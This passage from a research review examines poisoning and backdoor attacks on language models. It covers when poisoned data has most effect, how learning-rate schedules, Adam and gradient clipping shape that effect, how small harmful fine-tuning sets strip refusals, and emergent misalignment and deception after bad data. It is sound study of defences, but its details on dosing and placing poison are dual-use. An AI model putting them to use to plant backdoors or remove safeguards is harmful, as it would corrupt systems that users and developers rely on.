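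So at higher doses the late attack was more successful in the end, even though the model was harder to poison at that point. Twenty poisoned samples could work at the start of training and fail at the end. The amount of prior training also mattered, since a late attack needed more poison in the runs of 10,000 samples than in the runs of 1,000. Souly and colleagues suggest that harmless fine-tuning somehow shifts the weights to where the backdoor is harder to learn, but they say they have no good explanation.

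Batch size may account for part of the pattern. These runs used batches of 32, so 20 poisoned samples and their 20 refusals fill little more than one batch when they sit together. Spread through 10,000 samples, the same 20 would fall into about 20 different batches. If learning depends on the number of updates that contain poison, as the Pythia experiments suggested, spreading the poison evenly would make it much more effective for reasons unrelated to timing. Batch size doesn't explain why the start and the end differ, because the poison was equally concentrated in both. "Late" here also means only the end of the run. Even if the model follows harmless instructions consistently by then, its handling of harmful requests may still be changing.

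### How quickly do backdoors fade?

Forgetting gives late poison a much clearer advantage. Souly and colleagues trained the last of their three Pythia checkpoints on five poisoned batches, then on clean text for the rest of the schedule. The attack success rate fell roughly with the logarithm of the number of clean batches, so it dropped about as much between 10 and 100 clean batches as between 100 and 1,000. If that pattern holds over longer stretches, the exact position of the poison matters a great deal in the last few hundred batches and much less before that.

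A backdoor planted earlier in pretraining may be weaker but harder to notice. Right after poisoning, the model sometimes switched to German after phrases that merely resembled the trigger, which could give the backdoor away. Later training on clean data quickly corrected these mistakes, while the response to the real trigger faded slowly.

The content of the clean data matters as well as the amount. The Pythia attack still partly worked after nearly 1,000 clean batches, about a million sequences of ordinary text. Souly and colleagues then fine-tuned poisoned Pythia models on only 2,000 samples that answered a German question in English, and the attack success rate dropped almost to zero. For backdoored versions of GPT-3.5-turbo, 50 to 100 such samples had a large effect, and 100 were enough to bring the rate below 30%. Ordinary text rarely changes the weights behind a backdoor, whereas these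 corrective samples train the model directly against the planted behaviour. A developer who does not know the planted behaviour cannot choose corrective samples as well.

That may be why the much longer clean post-training in Hu and colleagues' experiments left the backdoor intact. It taught the agent to use a computer's command line but did not single out the attacker's command for correction. Their poison also came to 100 million tokens (0.1% of 100 billion), over 200 times as many as in the 250 documents that Souly and colleagues used. The backdoor worked more often in larger models. The final success rate of 92.7% mentioned earlier was for the model with 4 billion parameters. The rate was 51.9% with 1.7 billion and 13.1% with 0.6 billion, although all three were trained on the same amount of text. Hu and colleagues suspect that larger models are better at retaining a rare association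 through later training. If so, evidence from small models exaggerates how much safer developers are when the poison comes early.

*The Power of Backdoor Absorption in Community Training* (2026), a theoretical paper, assumes that forgetting is much more abrupt. In its model, an attacker needs a minimum number of consecutive malicious steps to install a backdoor, and a set number of consecutive honest steps then erases it completely. Under that assumption, only the last stretch of training could matter. The gradual decay in Pythia doesn't fit the assumption well, and Hu and colleagues' backdoor, which survived three clean stages, fits it even less. An attacker may also be able to poison both early and late stages. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) sets out a threat model in which the attacker poisons supervised fine-tuning and then the preference data of later stages.

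A similar recency effect appears with harmless data. In *Train Once, Answer All*, Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) ran ten experiments at once while pretraining a model with 1.5 billion parameters. In one, they added faint random noise to the model's internal representation of some of the text, as a watermark, then checked whether the finished model showed signs of having trained on it. Text from later in the run was easier to detect. In another, the model became much better at predicting a batch immediately after training on it, then lost a good part of the gain.

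Repetition also offset the forgetting in Bordt and Pawelczyk's experiment, which planted the answers to benchmark questions throughout the training text. Four copies of an answer raised the model's score on those questions by about one percentage point, and 144 copies raised it by 19. Neither this nor the watermark experiment measures harm. The model also sees a late watermark both more recently and when it is closer to convergence, so the experiments don't show which of the two makes the watermark easier to find.

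### Timing in federated learning

Experiments on federated learning compared early and late attacks several years before the language-model studies. In *Data Poisoning Attacks Against Federated Learning Systems*, Tolpegin, Truex and colleagues (2020) trained image classifiers with 50 participants, five of whom took part in each round. By default, a tenth of the participants were malicious and relabelled one class of picture as another, for example aeroplanes as birds. Each run lasted 200 rounds and the models converged before the end, so the last rounds came after convergence.

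The classifier could still reach good accuracy after early poisoning stopped. Tolpegin and colleagues concluded that attackers do the most damage by taking part in later rounds and being available often, so that the server selects them more frequently. This strategy makes sense for an attacker who cares only about the finished model. But the result does not show that a converged model is easier to damage, because honest participants had more time to repair the early attack than the late one.

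In later experiments by Wei and colleagues, the damage typically lasted another 30 to 50 rounds after the attackers left, so the 80 clean rounds that followed their early attack were enough to undo it. A fair comparison would give every attack the same number of clean rounds afterwards. Bagdasaryan and colleagues came closest to this, and they found that backdoors planted after the earliest rounds lasted longer.

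### Damage to the model as a whole

Backdoor experiments are a poor guide to attacks meant to ruin a model's performance on every input. A model that keeps learning from its users after release is an obvious target for such attacks. In *Accumulative Poisoning Attacks on Real-time Data*, Pang, Yang and colleagues (2021) trained an image classifier for 40 passes through its data and then attacked it. One poisoned batch lowered its accuracy from 83.4% to 72.1%. In a second version, they first fed it 1,000 batches of subtly altered images that kept its accuracy close to normal. A single batch of unaltered images then lowered its accuracy from 82.1% to 27.7%.

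A step that lowers the loss on one batch usually lowers it on others too, because their gradients point in similar directions. The preparation changed the weights so that a step that lowered the loss on the chosen batch raised it drastically on all others. *Exploring Model Dynamics for Accumulative Poisoning Discovery* (2023) points out that spreading the attack over many steps also lets the attacker avoid conspicuous changes to any one image.

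The attack shows that a well-trained model can collapse in one update and that accuracy may give little warning, but it is weak evidence about whether poisoning does more harm late in training. Pang and colleagues compared a prepared attack with an unprepared one at nearly the same point in training, and the preparation made the difference. They also designed each altered batch around the model's current weights, which someone who leaves documents on the web for a future pretraining run can't access.

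The opposite view, that poisoned text does more harm early in training, draws on the idea of critical learning periods. The term comes from biology, where an animal that cannot see properly during a short window early in life may never develop normal vision, even if its eyes recover. The similar claim about neural networks is that bad data at the start of training can leave a deficit that no amount of later clean training repairs. If this is right, the clean signal may be strongest when mistakes do the most harm.

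*Let the Neurons Die* (2026) tests whether early harm can last in a small classifier with 60,000 training examples. The attacker changes none of the examples or labels and only chooses which ones come first. The attack exploits a common type of artificial neuron that can get stuck at an output of zero. A stuck neuron receives no gradient, so later training has difficulty reviving it. The classifier was still less accurate several passes later, but the effect was modest and the experiment lasted only five passes. In a second experiment with specially generated images, some of the damage remained after five passes and some had largely disappeared. Early harm can therefore last, but these results are far from proof that it would persist through trillions of tokens in a large language model.

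In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, the 2026 language-model study closest to this question, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan pretrained pairs of models that differed only in whether a fixed fraction of the text was corrupted, and compared their perplexity on clean text at various points in training. The simplest theory predicts that harm grows with the square of the poisoned fraction, because near a minimum of the loss, the poison shifts the weights in proportion to that fraction and the loss rises with the square of the shift. A tenth of the poison would then do a hundredth of the harm. The measured harm instead followed a non-integer power of the fraction, and this power changed during training and differed between model sizes.

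Halder and colleagues explain the change over time through the curvature of the loss. Training settles quickly in the directions where the loss is steep and slowly in those where it is nearly flat. As the previous section showed, a little bad data can move the weights a long way in a flat direction. A longer run therefore reaches more of the directions in which poison has leverage. Suppose the remaining clean error shrinks with training time T as T^(−β), while the poison's influence grows as T^γ, with β larger than γ. For a poisoned fraction ε, the extra loss then includes two terms, proportional to

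ε × T^(γ−β) and ε² × T^(2γ).

The first term shrinks over time and the second grows. When these two terms dominate, as they should in larger models according to the theory, the harm falls at first and then rises. In smaller models, a mismatch between the training and test data dominates instead, and the harm grows from the start.

The turning point comes at a time proportional to ε^(−1/(β+γ)), so it comes later when there is less poison. If β and γ add up to 1, for example, cutting the poison to a tenth makes the turning point come ten times later. If an attacker controls only a very small share of the corpus, training might end before the turning point. Applying this theory to real language models depends on assumptions that Halder and colleagues leave for future work, and they used larger poisoned fractions than a typical backdoor attack. The poison was also present throughout training,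 so a longer run meant more poison as well as a model closer to convergence. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether the same dose would have done more harm if it had all come late.

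## Do the smaller steps at the end of training cancel the effect?

Developers usually lower the learning rate towards the end of a run, so a bad example that arrives late moves the weights less than it would have earlier. But less clean training follows, so more of that movement lasts. As a rough rule,

lasting effect ≈ gradient × learning rate × share that survives later training.

Suppose a run has 1,000 updates, and each clean update at the full learning rate removes 1% of the displacement remaining from an earlier bad example. At lower rates, clean updates remove proportionally less. The table shows how much displacement is left at the end of the run when the same bad example appears at different points, as a percentage of what it would initially cause at the full rate.

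| Training completed | Constant rate: lasting effect | Rate falling steadily to zero: rate | Share that survives | Lasting effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | under 0.01% | 100% | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| 50% | 0.7% | 50% | 29% | 14% |
| 70% | 5% | 30% | 64% | 19% |
| 90% | 37% | 10% | 95% | 10% |
| 99% | 90% | 1% | nearly 100% | 1% |

Lowering the learning rate to zero changes when the model is most vulnerable, but doesn't protect it against poison spread evenly through the data. At a constant rate, the last example has the largest effect. When the rate falls to zero, the effect is largest for examples about two thirds of the way through training and almost vanishes for those at the end. But earlier bad examples last longer, because the clean updates that would have erased them are also smaller. Averaged over the whole run, the lasting effect is about 10% under either schedule.

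The example keeps the gradient fixed, although under the hypothesis the gradient from bad examples is at least as large near convergence as it is earlier. This makes little difference at the very end of training, because the gradient from a flipped preference label only doubled on the way to convergence, which cannot make up for a hundredfold fall in the learning rate.

### Which updates last

AdamW, the optimiser behind most language models, also shrinks every weight slightly at each update, in proportion to the learning rate. Bergsma, Dey and Hestness (2025), in *Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs*, used this to express the finished weights as a weighted sum of all the updates. If η is the learning rate, λ the strength of the shrinking and T the last update, the coefficient of update i is

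ηᵢλ × (1 − ηᵢ₊₁λ) × … × (1 − η_Tλ).

The first part is the learning rate when the model saw the data, and the rest is the share that later shrinking leaves.

To see what a model had retained, researchers ran the finished model over its own training batches in the original order and recorded the loss on each. In a model with 610 million parameters, whose learning rate dropped to 1% of its peak after 70% of the run, the loss was lowest on batches from before the drop. The researchers then trained ten such models, each with 5 billion tokens of code-rich text in a different tenth of the run. The model that best predicted new code-rich text was the one that had seen this text in the tenth where the first model's loss was lowest.

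The coefficients overstated the influence of early batches, so Bergsma and colleagues added a correction that discounts those batches. They argue that the best weights for a given batch shift as the rest of the model changes, so an early update can lose its usefulness even if it is still present in the weights.

How far the learning rate falls also matters. *Straight to Zero* (2025), an earlier paper by the same researchers and other colleagues, found that models strongly overfitted their last batches if the rate stayed constant or fell only to a tenth of its peak, but not if it fell to zero. Instella-MoE's pretraining rate stopped at a tenth of its peak, so its last batches may have kept more influence than readers would expect from the word "decay", at least until midtraining began.

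### Poisoning with a falling learning rate

Souly and colleagues tested directly how the learning-rate schedule affects poisoning when fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. With a constant learning rate, 100 or more poisoned samples at the end of training worked well. When the rate fell linearly from the same starting value, poison at the end largely failed, which they attribute to the small learning rate there. In a run of 10,000 samples, for instance, 100 poisoned samples and their 100 matching refusals at the end would train at an average of 1% of the starting rate.

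Poison spread evenly through training worked about as well with the falling learning rate as with the constant one, as the worked example predicts. Poison placed at the beginning mostly failed under both schedules. The falling rate therefore removed the advantage of placing poison last, but the model was still vulnerable to an attacker whose samples the developer shuffles into the rest of the data, which is the more realistic case.

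An attacker can partly make up for a lower learning rate with more poisoned samples. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5-turbo to switch to German after a trigger, using 1,000 samples per run and varying a multiplier that sets the learning rate. The attack success rate passed 80% with 20 poisoned samples at a multiplier of 16, and with 90 at a multiplier of 1. Cutting the learning rate by a factor of 16 therefore meant the attack needed only 4.5 times as many poisoned samples. If that pattern held more widely, a moderate fall in the learning rate would be a modest obstacle. The runs did not test learning rates close to zero, so this conclusion does not extend to them.

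The experiments on Pythia's pretraining checkpoints are less conclusive. Souly and colleagues repeated their test with the learning rate Pythia had actually used at each checkpoint, which was higher at the earlier ones. The model still learned the backdoor after roughly the same number of batches, though the results were noisier at the earliest checkpoint. The rule above predicts faster learning at the higher rate, but the dose was as large as in the original test and may again have hidden any difference.

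### Adam and small gradients

The rule needs an adjustment for Adam, the optimiser on which AdamW is based, because Adam rescales gradients before using them. Small clean gradients therefore do not by themselves mean small steps. For each weight, Adam keeps a running average of recent gradients and another of their squares. It divides the first by the square root of the second, then multiplies the result by the learning rate. If every gradient became a hundred times smaller, the first average and the square root of the second would both shrink a hundredfold, and the step would stay the same.

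Adam amplifies poison near convergence only if the gradient noise shrinks along with the clean signal. The divisor depends on the size of each batch's gradient, noise included. If the clean signal fades but the noise stays constant, the divisor hardly changes, and Adam does not enlarge a poisoned sample's effect. The noise is most likely to shrink for weights that clean data seldom use, such as those that respond to a rare trigger.

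Adam also limits how far a sudden large gradient can move a weight in one update. Let b₁ be the fraction of the old average gradient that Adam keeps at each update, and b₂ the fraction of the old average square. Suppose the gradients for a weight have been close to zero for a long time and one of size g arrives. The average gradient becomes (1 − b₁)g and the average square becomes (1 − b₂)g², so the size of the step is

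learning rate × (1 − b₁)g / √((1 − b₂)g²) = learning rate × (1 − b₁) / √(1 − b₂).

Because g cancels, an even larger gradient would not produce a larger step. With b₁ = 0.9 and b₂ = 0.999, the step is limited to about 3.2 times the learning rate. Lowering b₂ to 0.95 reduces that limit to about 0.45 times the learning rate.

But the weight keeps moving afterwards because the average still contains the large gradient. If no other gradients oppose it and the learning rate stays constant, each step is b₁/√b₂ times the one before. The total movement is about 32 learning rates with b₂ = 0.999 and about 6 with b₂ = 0.95. The higher b₂ also keeps the divisor large for hundreds of updates, which slows any correction by small clean gradients. A single bad batch can therefore move the weight further than the one-step limit, but all these distances are multiples of the learning rate, so a schedule that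 falls to zero still shrinks them.

For ordinary data, b₁ and b₂ seem to matter less than the schedule. Bergsma and colleagues changed both substantially and found little difference in which batches the finished model retained best.

### What gradient clipping can limit

Developers often clip gradients as well. If the gradient of a batch is longer than a set threshold, they scale it down to that length. A fixed threshold gives less protection once ordinary gradients are small. With a threshold of 1, an ordinary batch early in training might have a gradient of length 5 and a bad one 10, and clipping reduces both to 1. Later, when ordinary gradients have a length of 0.1, a bad batch with a gradient of length 1 is not scaled down, so its gradient is ten times as long as an ordinary one.

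A stricter version clips each example's gradient before averaging, so that no single example can dominate a batch. *On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping* (Hong, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2020) tested this on small classifiers of pictures and shopping records. It used DP-SGD, a training method designed for privacy, which clips gradients this way and can also add random noise.

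They first compared the sizes of poisoned and clean gradients. Poisoned gradients were larger, and the ratio was higher for a retrained network that had already learned the clean pictures than for a model trained from scratch. This fits the hypothesis, but the model trained from scratch was also a simpler, linear one, so earlier training may not explain the whole difference. When the poison was a backdoor triggered by a white square, the gap shrank during retraining as the network learned the backdoor. Poisoned gradients do not always stay large, because a model that has learned what the attacker wants no longer gets the poisoned samples wrong.

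Clipping worked best against a single poisoned sample. On the shopping records, an attacker trying to make a linear model misclassify one chosen customer succeeded 47% of the time without clipping and 9% with a tight threshold. Clipping limits the effect of each sample but not how many samples push the model the same way, so when the attacker could add more, the success rate stayed above 94% at every threshold, although the average number of samples needed rose from about 1 to 5.

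The results were also mixed for attacks on a model's overall accuracy. With random label flips and 40 poisoned samples for every 100 clean ones, the model lost 2.8% of its accuracy without clipping and 1.1% with it. Clipping did not help against a stronger attack, and a tight threshold raised the accuracy loss from 17.8% to 21.7%.

Adding enough noise to stop attackers with several samples also made the models lose more than 60% of their accuracy. Hong and colleagues point out that DP-SGD adds the same amount of noise throughout training, while clean gradients shrink as the model learns, so the noise increasingly obscures them. They suggest basing the noise on the average gradient length in the previous pass through the data. A clipping threshold could also be based on recent gradients, though an attacker with enough samples might then raise it.

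### Saving the best data for last

Many developers keep their best data for a final phase of pretraining or for midtraining, often while the learning rate falls. *Data Schedules and Learning Rate Schedules Should Be Designed Together* (2026) lists GLM-4.5 and several other models from 2025 whose developers saved maths, code and other selected text for such a phase. If a small amount of good data has an unusually large effect in this phase, a small amount of bad data might too.

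Data added while the learning rate falls can still have a large effect. *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) compares two runs that started from the same checkpoint of a model with 1.9 billion parameters and lasted 50,000 updates while the learning rate fell. The only difference was that one run's data included 7% instruction data. The model from that run scored 51.2% instead of 43.8% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and 28.9% instead of 12.8% on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. Its score on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, was 57.8% instead of 63.2%. But neither run used the instruction data earlier, so the comparison does not show that adding it late caused the gain. Seven percent of the data in such a long phase is also far more text than most attackers could plant.

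In experiments that vary the position of data in training, the benefit of late data depends on the learning rate. Luo, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *How Learning Rate Decay Wastes Your Best Data in Curriculum-Based LLM Pretraining*, trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on 30 billion tokens, sorted from lowest to highest quality. At a constant learning rate, sorting the data worked clearly better than shuffling it. This advantage shrank as the rate fell further or for longer, and eventually became negligible.

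*Data Schedules and Learning Rate Schedules Should Be Designed Together* found that the best time to introduce maths data depended on the learning rate schedule. The experiment trained a pretrained model with 630 million parameters on another 21 billion tokens, of which 2.1 billion were maths. With a constant learning rate, putting all the maths at the end gave the lowest loss on maths text, but when the rate fell throughout, introducing the maths earlier and mixing it with ordinary text worked better. The best results came from keeping the rate high when the maths arrived and lowering it only near the end.

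The same reasoning may explain a puzzle about Llama 3, a family of models from 2024. Its developers found that ending training with the training problems for two maths tests greatly helped the version with 8 billion parameters but not the one with 405 billion. Bergsma and colleagues calculate that the larger model's final phase lasted only about three updates, while the learning rate fell from 8 × 10⁻⁷ to zero, so the model could retain almost nothing from it.

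The learning rate scales the updates from good and bad examples alike, so these findings probably apply to poison as well, and advice on getting more from good late data could also increase the risk from bad late data. Luo and colleagues recommend ending at about a third of the peak rate when the best data come last. Yano, Kiyono and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning*, go further and keep the rate constant after its initial rise. A developer who follows either approach has more reason to check the final data.

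Luo and colleagues' other remedy is less favourable to a last-minute attack. They keep the learning rate constant and average the weights from the last six checkpoints, with the final one counting for 20% of the average. Poison that arrived after the fifth checkpoint would move the averaged weights only about a fifth as far as it moved the final checkpoint's own weights. Averaging protects less against poison that arrives earlier, because more of the checkpoints then contain it.

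Larger batches can also reduce noise at the end of training, but they work better against random errors than against an attack. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Should LLMs Consume High-Quality Data?*, analysed a simplified model with random label errors and a constant learning rate. An error's influence fell as a power of the training time remaining, so late errors mattered most, and a larger batch reduced their influence. A larger batch does not weaken coordinated poison in the same way, because poisoned samples that make up 1% of the data still make up about 1% of the batch.

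Some reinforcement learning runs do not lower the learning rate toward the end, so they do not reduce the effect of late errors this way. Instella-MoE's RLVR stage, for example, used the same learning rate for the last batch as for the first, so a wrong reward in the last batch would not have been scaled down.

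## Why can a small fine-tuning set change a fully trained model?

People often cite fine-tuning attacks first as evidence that late training is fragile. Fine-tuning comes at the end of the pipeline, and a few dozen examples can undo safety training that used thousands or even millions.

Several companies let customers fine-tune a private copy of a model on examples they upload. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned models on harmful requests paired with compliant answers. They then gave each model 330 other harmful requests and measured the share of answers that GPT-4 rated as fully harmful. Training on ten examples, each seen five times, raised that share from 1.8% to 88.8% for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. For Llama-2-7b-Chat, an open model from Meta, it rose from 0.3% to 50% after five updates, and to 80% with 100 examples.

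Harmless data can do this too, though usually to a lesser degree. GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate rose from 5.5% to 31.8% after one pass through Alpaca, a common set of ordinary instructions. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found a larger effect in some open models, which had refused almost every harmful request but answered up to 85.7% of them after fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples.

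In a larger dataset, a small share of harmful examples is enough to change a model's behaviour. In *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned 24 open models on 5,000 examples each, up to 2% of them harmful. Larger models generally learned more of the harmful behaviour, although Google's Gemma-2 family showed the opposite trend. The link with size was statistically significant for answering harmful requests and for political bias, but not for a backdoor that produced vulnerable code. The learning rate fell to zero in every run, which fits the earlier finding that a falling rate gives little protection against poison mixed through the data.

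Bowen and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-4o through OpenAI's service on a dataset that was 2% harmful. The model's refusal rate on harmful requests that used a known jailbreak fell from 94% to 4%. More recent studies have used GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Olmo 3.1, but these are well behind the best models of late 2026, which may respond differently.

### How much bad data causes emergent misalignment?

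A model can also pick up bad behaviour that its fine-tuning data never showed. Betley and colleagues discovered this in 2025 when they fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code. The model began to praise Nazis and give dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. They called this emergent misalignment. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) adds that researchers should count a change as emergent misalignment only if fine-tuning caused it outside the training subject, and should separate it from a simple loss of ability.

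Several studies have varied the share of bad data. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, mixed good and bad answers on the same subject. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally*, added bad medical answers to ordinary instructions and tested whether models would contradict their own beliefs under pressure. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, mixed insecure code with ordinary chat. Their results differ widely:

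| Study | Model | Bad data | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | GPT-4o | Subtly wrong health advice | Misalignment appeared at 25% bad data |
| Wang and colleagues | GPT-4o | Insecure code | Mild misalignment appeared at 75% |
| Hu, Wang and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | Wrong medical advice | Honesty score fell by a quarter at 1% |
| Hu, Wang and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | Wrong medical advice | Honesty score fell by 8% at 1% |
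| Dubiński and colleagues | GPT-4o | Insecure code | Under 0.4% of answers misaligned, even at 90% |
| Dubiński and colleagues | GPT-4o, prompted to answer in a code format | Insecure code | 22.3% of answers misaligned at 20% |

The last two rows suggest why no single threshold exists. The standard test questions resemble ordinary chat, so the chat examples train the model to behave well on that kind of question. They do much less to correct its behaviour when a prompt looks like the insecure code. The code format then works like an unintended trigger. Even with only 5% insecure code, the models gave some misaligned answers in this format.

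Dubiński and colleagues found the same pattern with a set of recipes in which the harmful 20% were all for fish. GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to 8.7% of prompts about being bored on a fishing trip, and to none about being bored on a road trip. As in Clarke and colleagues' experiment with lists of numbers, the clean data helped limit the bad behaviour to a particular context. A low misalignment score on general questions can therefore miss problems that appear only in certain contexts. Wang and colleagues found another early sign inside the model. At 5% bad data, a feature linked to misalignment became more active while the test score was still zero.

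The 1% figures also call for some caution, because Hu, Wang and colleagues found on a separate test that Llama's deception rate did not rise steadily with the share of bad data. The rate was 25.7% with no bad data, 21.1% with 5%, 30.6% with 30% and 26.7% with 50%. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) also reports substantial dishonesty with 1% to 5% bad data, and more at higher percentages.

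At the other extreme, *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?* (Ouyang, T and Jin, 2025) reports that GPT-4o's moral alignment clearly suffered only when more than 75% of the data was wrong. But the researchers conclude by warning of a dramatic loss of safety at 10%, which contradicts their results section. Two of the three authors also work for a company that sells training data, so the paper is weak support for either threshold.

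Percentages also count all bad examples equally. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) estimated how much individual training examples contributed to misalignment and concluded that dividing data into benign and malign is too simple. Even harmless data may have some effect. In *Position* (2026), a critique of misalignment research, a model fine-tuned on aesthetic preferences gave misaligned answers 5.9% of the time, about the same rate as some models trained on deliberately bad code. Without a harmless comparison set, researchers can therefore blame bad data for a change that fine-tuning on harmless data would also have caused.

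### Late in the pipeline, early in a new objective

A fully trained model is still far from convergence on a harmful fine-tuning set, because it has learned to refuse and every example in the set rewards it for complying. Suppose the model gives the opening of a refusal a probability of 99% and the opening of a compliant answer 1%. By the logistic calculation used earlier for preference pairs, a harmful example's push toward compliance is then at 99% of its maximum strength. The loss starts high and falls quickly, as it does at the start of any new task.

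In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) tracked how Llama-2-7B-Chat changed during fine-tuning on harmful answers. The loss and gradients on these answers started out high, especially for the first few tokens. The share of harmful requests the model answered rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two updates, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six.

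The model may still be near convergence on its old objective of refusing harmful requests. Guo and colleagues' measurements support this. In most layers, safety training had reduced the average squared gradient on refusals about a hundredfold, measured along the direction where it was largest. That corresponds to gradients about a tenth as large, so the clean signal for refusing had faded. In the example above, a refusal's gradient would have only 1% of its maximum strength, and it would take 99 refusals to cancel one harmful example.

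However, the weakness of that signal doesn't matter if the fine-tuning set contains no refusals. As with the Pythia checkpoints, a better test would mix the bad examples with clean ones, here refusals, at several points in safety training.

Wang and colleagues fine-tuned the usual GPT-4o and a version without safety training on the same bad advice, and both became misaligned to a similar degree. When they used reinforcement learning to reward bad answers from o3-mini, a reasoning model, the version without safety training became more misaligned than the safety-trained one. Neither result suggests that finishing safety training makes a model easier to corrupt. But they compared only two kinds of model, and they measured emergent misalignment, which is a different behaviour from answering harmful requests.

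### Why do so few examples have such a large effect?

One explanation is that the fine-tuning data contain little to oppose the change. Qi, Zeng and colleagues tested this by adding safe examples, which paired harmful requests with refusals, to their 100 harmful ones:

| Safe examples added | Fully harmful answers from GPT-3.5 Turbo |
|---|---|
| 0 | 91.8% |
| 10 | 72.1% |
| 50 | 26.4% |
| 100 | 23.0% |

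To counteract poisoned data, clean data has to train the model against the same behaviour. In Bowen and colleagues' main test of harmful requests, at least 98% of the data was harmless passages from books, which gave the model no practice in refusing. Similarly, clean text without a trigger does little to counter a backdoor.

In Guo and colleagues' experiments, fine-tuning on a small harmless set could destroy most refusals, while a comparable run lowered accuracy on science questions by only about 10%. A lack of opposing training signal does not explain this difference. Other researchers had suggested that the damage comes from a few harmless examples that happen to push against the weights safety training relies on. Guo and colleagues compared examples whose gradients conflicted strongly with safety, examples whose gradients conflicted little, and a random sample. All three sets did similar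 damage, so the damage does not depend on unusual examples.

Refusals may be easier to lose because safety training mainly changes the first few words of an answer. Qi, Panda and colleagues found that Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96% of its answers to harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". Its word predictions differed from those of the original pretrained model, which had no safety training, mostly at the start of an answer. The pretrained model answered 68.6% of harmful requests. This rate fell to between 2% and 16% when the researchers supplied the first words of a refusal, depending on the words they used.

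Training tends to stop at this shortcut because a pretrained model that has begun to refuse will usually continue, so the later words of a refusal produce small gradients. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) proves a version of this for gradient descent, and *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) also attributes shallow safety training to a learning signal that weakens along the answer. The clean signal therefore also fades within an answer, from one word to the next, and the later words are left almost untrained for cases where the model starts to comply.

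Qi, Panda and colleagues then changed the fine-tuning loss to discourage large changes to the first five tokens of a response. After training on 100 harmful examples, Llama-2-7B-Chat answered 4.6% of harmful requests instead of 88.9%, and Gemma-1.1-7B-IT answered 1.9% instead of 81.6%. The models still learned ordinary tasks about as well as they did with the standard loss. The drop in harmful answers is strong evidence that the opening words matter, because the researchers intervened on them directly.

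Shallow training is probably not the whole explanation, though. In another experiment, training Llama to return to a refusal even after beginning a harmful response made it much better at resisting several jailbreaks. It also lost less of its safety when fine-tuned on harmless data. Harmful fine-tuning still worked, although often less well.

A related explanation is that the harmful behaviour already exists in the model, so fine-tuning only has to select it. One sign of this is that pretrained Llama will answer harmful requests. Guo and colleagues also found that in a model that had stopped refusing, the internal signal for refusal still grew from layer to layer, but the signal for compliance grew sooner and ended up stronger. Starting responses with a fixed refusal-style opening halved the rate of harmful answers without changing any weights.

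The same idea could explain emergent misalignment. Wang and colleagues compared GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning using a sparse autoencoder, a network that separates a model's internal activity into simpler features. One feature responded to quotations from morally dubious characters in pretraining text. Strengthening this "toxic persona" feature made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it made the fine-tuned models behave better. Wang and colleagues propose that a model learns many characters during pretraining, and that fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens the characters likely to give it, which also brings out their other behaviour.

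Their reinforcement learning experiments also support this. A reward is a single number, which carries far less information than a written answer, yet rewarding bad advice still produced broad misalignment. It seems unlikely that the model learned so much new behaviour from so little information. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that they could use a model's internal activity on test questions before fine-tuning to predict how aligned its answers would be afterwards.

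However, different datasets probably don't all cause misalignment through the same internal mechanism. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) extracted a direction of internal activity associated with misalignment from a version of Olmo 3.1 trained on insecure code. Removing this direction from a version trained on bad medical advice made it more misaligned, while removing the medical version's own direction made it less misaligned. Different datasets may therefore bring out different existing behaviours.

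The last explanation is recency. Researchers usually test a model straight after harmful fine-tuning, before other training can overwrite the change. Souly and colleagues' fine-tuning runs showed how much this can matter for a backdoor. Recency explains why an effect is still present at the end of training, but it does little to explain why five updates were enough to produce it. It also does not easily explain why the model kept its science knowledge from pretraining better than its refusals, which it learned more recently.

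### Good examples can reverse the damage

In many experiments, small sets of good examples readily undo the effects of bad ones, which suggests that bad examples have no special advantage in a trained model. Wang and colleagues took a GPT-4o model that had become misaligned through training on insecure code and fine-tuned it on secure code. After 35 updates of four examples each, its misalignment score was close to zero. Fine-tuning on correct health advice brought the score down to 0.5%, even though the original bad data had nothing to do with health.

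Refusals can return even faster. In *Safety at One Shot*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) took models damaged by harmful fine-tuning and trained them for ten passes on one carefully chosen refusal. The share of harmful requests the models answered fell from 95.5% to zero for Llama 3 8B, from 98.5% to 16.4% for Mistral 7B, and from 98.8% to 10.0% for Qwen2.5 7B. The final Mistral and Qwen rates were slightly below their rates before the harmful fine-tuning. Performance on ordinary tasks hardly changed. GPT-4.1 answered 12.4% of harmful requests after harmless fine-tuning, and training it on ten safe examples, the minimum OpenAI's fine-tuning service accepted, reduced this to zero.

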